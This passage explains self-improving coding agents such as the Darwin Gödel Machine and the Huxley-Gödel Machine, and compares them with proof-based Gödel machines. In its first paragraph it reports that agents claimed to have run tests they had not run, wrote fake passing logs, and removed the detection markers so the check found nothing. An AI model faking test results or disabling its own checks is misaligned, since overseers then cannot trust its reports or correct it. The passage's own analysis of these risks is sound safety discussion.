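A more serious problem is that an agent can raise its score without getting better at the task. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, reported that agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had not run, and even wrote fake logs showing that the tests had passed. The researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected using special markers in the logs. One agent removed the markers without solving the problem, so the detector found nothing wrong. The researchers could trace what had happened because they kept a record of every change.

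The method also assumes that an agent that scores well on programming tasks will be good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found that an agent's score is often a poor guide to how well it improves itself. They instead judge an agent by how well its descendants perform. Their agent matched the best human-designed coding agents on another version of SWE-bench, which they call "human-level" performance. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure of descendants' performance as an approximation to the ideal of the Gödel machine. It also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

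### What is lost without proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system can improve itself without proving that its changes help. This counts against Schmidhuber's view that little can be done where no proof exists. The experiments changed only the software around a fixed language model, so they do not show that such improvement will continue indefinitely.

A proof in a Gödel machine would cover every situation its axioms describe, including any later rewrites that the change leads to. A good benchmark score is evidence about tasks similar to those in the benchmark, but it provides little evidence about rare situations or what the system will become after another hundred changes. The agent that removed the markers is a small example of the danger, because it weakened the check that was supposed to judge it. A Gödel machine could fail in a related way, by provably increasing a utility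 function that does not express what its designers want.

Developers can test the parts of a system that change and prove properties of the parts that stay fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot alter the archive or how the system selects parents, and they run in a sandbox that limits their access to other systems. Some other systems leave less fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that they have improved at several kinds of task.
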